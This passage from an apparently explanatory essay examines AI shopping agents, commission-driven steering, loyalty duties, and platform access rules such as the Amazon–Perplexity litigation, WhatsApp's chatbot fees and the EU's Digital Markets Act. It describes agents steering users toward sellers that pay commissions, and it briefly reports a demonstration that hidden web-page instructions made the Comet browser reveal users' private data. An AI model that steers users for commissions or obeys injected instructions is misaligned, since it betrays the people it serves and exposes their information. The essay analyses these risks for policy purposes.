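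The steering agent's owner would have to charge her $300 a year, or $25 a month, to replace its commission income. An owner that had been taking commissions honestly would need to charge only $12.50 a month.

Adding a subscription while keeping the commissions is less reliable. Her subscription fee is the same whichever seller the agent picks, so steering still earns an extra $150. The subscription deters steering only if she might find out and cancel. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of finding out this year and would otherwise stay for five more years. With a $12.50 monthly subscription, an honest agent earns $300 a year from her, including commissions, or $1,500 in all. Steering creates a 10 percent chance of losing that $1,500, and the expected loss of $150 cancels the gain. If the chance of discovery is only 5 percent, the subscription has to be $37.50 a month to cancel the gain.

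She may reasonably refuse to pay. At $25 a month, an agent without commissions costs her $300 a year, the same as the steering did. If A's goods were only 4 percent worse value, steering would cost her $120 a year, and the free agent would be the better deal.

Charging every seller the same commission rate removes the agent's reason to prefer A. But the agent would still earn $40 on an $800 dishwasher, $35 on a $700 one, and nothing for telling her to repair the machine she has. Passing every commission on to her would remove this bias, but the agent's owner would again have to rely on subscriptions for income.

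### Duties of loyalty and disclosure

The law requires lawyers and trustees to put their clients' interests first, and some reformers want AI agents to have a similar duty of loyalty. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes a joint project by Consumer Reports and Stanford on this idea. Greenwood's *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* gives the example of Bob, who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent would compare machines by Bob's criteria, regardless of what manufacturers might pay.

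Some companies could accept the duty voluntarily. The GliaNet Alliance, which has discussed loyal agents with Consumer Reports, promotes a pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries, according to Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*. Consumer Reports has also published a standard for AI products that handle money, which makes the customer's financial interests the primary objective. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa sent people to a workshop on the subject. Unlike attending a workshop, accepting a binding duty could cost these companies commissions.

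Enforcing a duty also requires a way to detect violations. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) is an early attempt to test an agent's conduct against legal duties, such as carrying out instructions faithfully and staying within them. It has only 47 hand-picked scenarios, and it tested a stand-in agent rather than one of the project's prototypes. The Loyal Agents Initiative itself warns against treating the pass rates as broad evidence.

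No single recommendation proves disloyalty, because the agent's owner can always say that A's dishwasher seemed better. A tester with the owner's cooperation could run the same request 1,000 times with A paying the commission and 1,000 times with B paying it. A loyal agent would recommend A about equally often in both cases. If it chose A 60 percent of the time when A paid and 50 percent when B paid, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. A regulator could require the owner to cooperate, but other outsiders usually can't see or change the commissions.

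Disclosure is easier to require. The agent could state beside its recommendation that it will earn $40 if the user buys from seller A and nothing if she buys from seller B. She could then look at B's offer herself, though she uses an agent partly to avoid that work.

There is also evidence that disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the guesses were high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The participants did not discount the advice enough and ended up worse off. The people who set commissions for software services might also feel freer to exaggerate once they have disclosed them.

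Since 2013 Britain has gone further by barring advisers on retail investments from taking commissions on new sales. Sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, which suggests that the commissions had been influencing the advice. But some advisers stopped serving people with small savings, who would not or could not pay a fee large enough to cover the work.

Even a careful organisation may find commissions hard to refuse. Consumer Reports takes no advertising and buys the products it tests, but it earns commissions when readers buy through links on its website. It says the money supports its nonprofit work. Its testers can reach their verdicts before anyone adds a link. That separation is harder to arrange in an agent that recommends and buys in a single step.

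### Will people pay for protection from something free?

In 2021, Fukuyama raised an objection to his own argument by asking why nobody was already selling middleware successfully if people wanted it so much. The services on Bluesky suggest he was right to worry, but people pay for other kinds of software at very different rates.

A service that costs $300,000 a year to run and charges $84 a year, the price of Blacksky's cheapest subscription, would need about 3,600 subscribers to cover its costs. If the same share of its users subscribed as at Blacksky, it would need 12 million users. It would need 71,000 users if about one in 20 paid, as with ChatGPT in 2025, and 21,000 if one in six paid, as with Norton's owner, Gen.

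These services differ in whether only subscribers benefit. ChatGPT keeps some features for people who pay, and a paid copy of Norton protects its buyer's own computer. Blacksky's moderation makes the community more pleasant for everyone, including members who don't pay. An agent's provider can restrict it to paying users, so it should be closer to ChatGPT than to Blacksky.

But ChatGPT's subscribers are mostly paying for better answers and more use, and may not think about loyalty. A company could offer both by charging for a useful agent and promising that it takes no commissions. It would still compete with agents that cost nothing to use, and most customers never notice when those agents steer them.

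Charging users can also seem unfair. In a post titled "Who should pay for online safety?", Block Party wrote that it greeted each new user with "gratitude…and sadness". Its customers were often people under attack, and a subscription made them pay for other people's behaviour.

A new company selling a loyal agent would need only to cover its own costs, not match the income of a company whose agent steers users. If those costs were $100 a year per person, the woman who loses $300 to steering could pay $100 and be $200 better off. Someone who spends $1,000 a year through an agent would lose only $50 to steering at the same rates, so he would be better off staying with the free agent.

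## Interoperability rules and the price of access

A loyal shopping agent with plenty of subscribers would still need access to the shops. A shop, social network or AI developer can block an outside service, change the interface it depends on, or charge so much for access that the service goes out of business. In December 2023, for example, the start-up Beeper found a way to send Apple's iMessages from Android phones, and Apple changed its systems within days to stop it. Microsoft had similar power over the antivirus companies that needed access to the Windows kernel.

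### Three kinds of access

Platforms usually admit outside software through an application programming interface (API), an official connection for other companies' programs. Interoperability rules legally require platforms to let outside services connect, but the rules differ in what they let users do.

Data portability lets a user take a copy of her data elsewhere. She can download her posts and contacts and upload them to a smaller network, but her friends are still on the old one, and her copy is out of date as soon as one of them posts something.

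Delegated access lets a user authorise a service to use her account for her. She can stay on a large network while a filtering company reads the replies as they arrive and hides the abusive ones. She can withdraw her permission at any time.

Interoperability in the narrow sense means that two systems work together while both keep running. For example, someone who joins a smaller social network can still exchange messages with friends on a larger one, as people with different email providers do.

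Middleware and shopping agents mostly need delegated access, which lets them act within a service on a user's behalf. A right to download their data would help users leave a service, but it would not help a filter that has to see each reply before the user does.

### What a fee does to a small service

Suppose a filtering service has 100,000 users. Each user brings in $3 a month and costs $2 a month to serve. The service also spends $40,000 a month on salaries and rent, however many users it has.

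| Monthly access fee per user | Left over per user | Users needed to cover $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | 40,000 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | 80,000 |
| $1.50 | −$0.50 | No number is enough |

At a fee of $0.50 the service survives, but a new competitor would need twice as many users as before to break even. At $1.50 the service loses $50,000 a month before it pays any salaries, and each new user adds to the loss. It could raise its price to $4.50 and hope that at least 40,000 users stay, but the platform could then raise the fee again.

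The platform may not want to agree to a lower fee. If it loses $2 a month in advertising for each person who uses the filter, it will want at least $2 to let the filter connect, and the filter's provider can pay at most $1. A law that grants a right to connect but leaves the price to negotiation would not close that gap. If sending the data costs the platform five cents per user, a law that capped the fee at that cost would leave the provider with 95 cents per user.

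### Twitter's prices and the banks' bills

Developers could once read many Twitter posts for free. In January 2023 the company cut off apps such as Tweetbot, which people used instead of Twitter's own app, and in March it published new prices. For $100 a month, a developer could read 10,000 posts, about as many as one person sees in a month at 300 a day. A later plan offered a million posts for $5,000, or about $45 per person at the same rate. Prices for large customers started at $42,000 a month, which is the price Block Party faced before it closed its service.

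Elon Musk said that scammers were abusing the free access, and a small fee might well have deterred them. But these prices also excluded almost any filter that ordinary users could afford. Hogg and colleagues single out X (formerly Twitter) as a platform that has become less open. In late 2025 X began testing charges based on use, which suit small developers better than a large flat fee, though X still sets the rates.

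The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave American consumers a right to their own financial data, but the price of access has remained unsettled for years. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that required banks to share the data with companies their customers had authorised, and barred the banks from charging for it. Banks sued immediately. Under new leadership, the bureau first asked the court to strike down the rule and then decided to rewrite it.

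In July 2025, while the rule was in doubt, JPMorgan Chase sent price lists to data aggregators, the companies that connect budgeting and payment apps to bank accounts. Forbes reported that one of them, Plaid, might have to pay $300 million a year, more than three-quarters of its 2024 revenue. JPMorgan and Plaid agreed on an undisclosed price that September. In October a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until the bureau finished reconsidering it.

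JPMorgan had a reasonable complaint about volume. According to CNBC, aggregators sent it 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, and customers had started only 13 percent of them. A small charge per request would discourage unnecessary requests. A bill of $300 million probably does more than that, especially when the bank offers payment services that compete with the apps.

The banks also argued that the 2010 law gives rights to consumers and their representatives, and that a commercial aggregator is neither. Courts will have to answer much the same question about whether an AI agent counts as its user's representative.

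### Is it the user or the agent that visits?

Ethan Zuckerman, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a browser extension that would empty a Facebook user's news feed by unfollowing all of their friends, groups and pages. Meta had threatened the maker of a similar tool in 2021 and banned him from its services, so in May 2024 Zuckerman asked a federal court to declare his tool lawful before he built it. He relied on a 1996 law that protects people who give users the means to block material they find objectionable. The judge dismissed *Zuckerman v. Meta* that November because the tool did not yet exist, without deciding whether it would be legal. He may sue again after building it, but other developers in his position would have to pay to build their tools and risk a ban before they could get a ruling.

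Perplexity, an AI search company, built a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop on Amazon. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping and refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August.

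The appeals court's decision depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the shopper's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the shopper, using the assistant as a tool, is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws it had cited. Courts might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers.

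The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports. But they expressly declined to set rules for AI agents in general, as McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In a footnote, they left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment published with McCarthy's piece, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now be able to sue.

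Amazon has since turned to contract law. The Ninth Circuit let its ruling stand on 10 September, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted.

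Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages, where it sells advertising. This complaint is less persuasive, because many people would use an agent to avoid the shop's own ranking.

A shop needs some way to tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's program. But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to block. Requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore give shops more power over them, unless the rule also gave agents some right of access.

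### WhatsApp's door and its toll

Meta wants Muse to shop on Amazon, but it has tried to keep other companies' chatbots out of WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 it introduced terms that "completely exclude" competitors of its own chatbot, Meta AI, according to the Italian Competition Authority (2025). The terms were due to take full effect on 15 January 2026. OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft were among the companies that withdrew their chatbots from WhatsApp.

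In December, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while it investigated. Meta responded by charging chatbot owners about $0.0691 per reply in Italy from 16 February, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*. At that rate, ten replies a day to one person would cost the owner about $21 a month. A service with $1 a month left over per user could afford 14 replies to each user.

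In March Meta made a similar offer across Europe, at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message depending on the country, Dataconomy reported. On 9 June the European Commission, the EU's competition regulator, ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, according to its announcement, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission's provisional view was that the fee was "in practice equivalent" to the ban. Meta faces fines of up to 10 percent of its yearly revenue if it disobeys.

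Meta replied that OpenAI and other giants would now get a paid product for free, subsidised by the European companies that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). But the order only restores the earlier terms, under which Meta did not charge for replies to users, though a chatbot may send far more of them than a shop answering its customers. The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments about technical strain, according to MLex's summary of the full decision, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

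The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029. Meta appealed in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. There is still no final decision on whether Meta broke the law.

Meta's price list shows that whether it charges outside chatbots for access depends on the wording of each country's order. Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform* applies the policy only where the law requires Meta to admit these chatbots. Meta has admitted them in Brazil since March, charging for each message, and in Türkiye since 15 October 2026, free of charge. Users in both countries have the same right on paper to an outside chatbot, but a company with thin margins can easily offer one only in Türkiye.

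### What the law now requires

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the Commission designates, such as Alphabet, Apple and Meta. Several of its articles cover access, and most of those also set the price of that access.

| Article | What the gatekeeper must provide | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 6(7) | Outside services and devices can use the same operating-system features as the gatekeeper's own | Free |
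| 6(9) | Users, and services they authorise, get continuous, real-time access to the users' data | Free |
| 6(11) | Rival search engines get data on searches and clicks | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory |
| 7 | Other messaging services can exchange messages with the gatekeeper's | Free |

None of these articles clearly gives a filter the right to rearrange someone's Facebook feed. Article 6(9) comes closest, but it only covers reading the user's data, and a filter also has to change what the platform shows. Article 7 covers messaging between people, and the Commission relied on general competition law to get chatbots back into WhatsApp.

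General competition law is less precise about price. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on Google's refusal to allow an app for charging electric cars onto Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The court held that a dominant company may break the law by refusing outsiders access to a platform it built for them to use, even if they could survive without it. It added that the company may ask for an appropriate payment, which leaves room for years of dispute over the amount.

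In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what the DMA requires of Google. One concerns Article 6(7) and the Android features used by Gemini, Google's AI service. If Gemini can respond to a spoken command or act inside other apps, an outside assistant should be able to do so equally well. The other concerns Article 6(11), including whether AI chatbot providers may claim access to Google's search data. The Commission planned to finish both within six months. Such proceedings turn a general duty into a list of technical steps, which gives the gatekeeper fewer ways to comply in name only.

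In the United States, Utah has gone furthest in requiring interoperability from social media companies. Its Digital Choice Act, signed in March 2025 and effective 1 July 2026, requires them to let users share their data, including their social connections, with other services through an open protocol. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation. The act should help new networks, which need users' contacts, more than filters, which need some control over an existing network's feed.

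### The case for a right of access

The argument for access rules has four premises: users want outside services, those services cannot reach users without the platform, the platform has reasons to shut them out, and a rule can stop this without doing more harm than good.

Demand for independent layers is uncertain. Twitter's interface was cheap or free for most of its history, but few companies built a lasting business on filtering tweets. Free access under Article 7 also attracted few companies at first. The first two outside apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected to WhatsApp in November 2025, about 20 months after Meta's duty began, and both were tiny.

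Dependence on the platform varies. Meta told the Commission that chatbots do not need WhatsApp, and ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people through its own app. A small, little-known company would find that much harder. A filter for Facebook has no alternative, since it is only useful on Facebook.

Platforms also admit many outside services voluntarily, because useful additions attract users. They tend to stop when an outside service threatens their advertising income or competes with something they sell, as chatbots in WhatsApp compete with Meta AI. *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* (Singh, 2025) concludes that compulsory access on uniform terms is not enough and that the law should also bar social networks from offering their own ranking. That ban would remove the conflict of interest but also take away a feed that many people are content with.

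The strongest objections concern the harm a rule might do. One, raised by Keller, is the risk to the privacy of a user's friends. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook, and the quiz's maker collected data on up to 87 million people. A rule could limit services to the data they need for the task and ban them from keeping or reselling the rest, but somebody would have to enforce those limits against hundreds of small companies, some of them abroad.

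An agent can be a security risk even when its maker is honest. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden instructions on a web page could make Comet reveal a user's private information. Requiring Amazon to admit every agent would let in the ones that are easy to trick, but if Amazon decides which agents are safe, it can use security as a pretext to reject competitors.

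British open banking offers a way around this. From January 2018, the competition authority made the nine largest banks give outside companies free access to accounts when customers agreed. The banks also had to pay for a common technical standard. The financial regulator decides which companies qualify, so a bank cannot reject one just because it is a competitor. Growth was slow but respectable, with about 7 million users after five years and more than 15 million by mid-2025.

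The American record complicates the comparison. The consumer bureau estimated in 2024 that at least 100 million Americans had given outside companies access to their accounts without any rule in force. Many had handed over their passwords, and this worked mainly because banks had not yet charged much for access. Apparently, a market can grow large on informal access, and one big bank can then threaten most of a company's revenue.

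The remaining objection is that free access lets competitors use what the platform paid to build. If Apple must share each new iPhone feature on the day it launches, Apple has somewhat less reason to develop the feature or to launch it in Europe. Apple did delay several features there in 2024 and blamed the DMA. A fee that covers costs and some share of the investment would answer this objection better than free access does. But a regulator would have to calculate those costs, which the platform knows best and has a reason to exaggerate.

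Phone numbers are the usual example of a portability rule that worked. American mobile customers have been able to keep their numbers when they switch carriers since 2003. The economist Minjung Park later found that prices fell by about 1 percent on the smallest plans and almost 7 percent on the largest. But a phone number is a single fact that contains no information about the customer's friends, and every phone company handles it the same way. A social feed or an AI agent's connection to a shop is far more complicated, and the platform may redesign it every month.

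### A right to connect to AI models

A subscriber to a chat app usually has no official way to add a filter, unlike a business that builds its own application. An access rule could require the developer to send each prompt and reply through a filter the user has chosen, such as one that checks medical advice or one that a parent picks for a child.

Checking exchanges can be inexpensive. Suppose someone has 600 exchanges a month, each with a 2,000-character prompt and a reply of the same length. Checking them with Amazon's content filter would cost 36 cents at the listed price. If the developer charged one cent per exchange for the connection, that would add $6, twice what the example service earns from a user. The rule would therefore have to set the price of access as well as grant the right to it.

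The user's filter should also supplement the developer's safeguards rather than replace them, since a criminal would choose a filter that blocks nothing. The filter's owner would read some very private conversations, much as Avast could see its users' browsing. Running the filter on the user's device would reduce that risk but limit the filter's capabilities.

Exporting memory and logs is easier. A complete export would let a competitor's assistant start with everything the old one had learned about a person's diet, budget and family. European data protection law already gives people a right to data they have provided, but regulators have not interpreted it to cover what a company infers about them, and an assistant's memory contains both. Anthropic has offered a workaround, a prompt that users paste into another chatbot to get a list of what it has stored about them, but users cannot easily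 tell whether the list is complete.

If a shopping agent had to export a log of the offers it considered and the commissions it earned, an outside service could also compare thousands of users' logs and detect steering that no single customer would notice. Because those logs would mention other people, such as a friend the agent bought a present for, the service would need strict limits on what it keeps.

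Routers and user-side intermediaries such as Duck.ai need access to the models, and developers can withdraw it. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool company Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice. Anthropic understandably did not want to supply a competitor, but Windsurf's customers lost a service they were using.

Developers need to be able to cut off customers quickly, for example when someone uses a model to plan cyberattacks. A rule could allow immediate suspension for suspected misuse and require notice, a stated reason and a right of appeal in other cases. The rule would also have to require the same prices for comparable customers. Otherwise, a developer that could no longer refuse an intermediary could charge it twice as much as everyone else.
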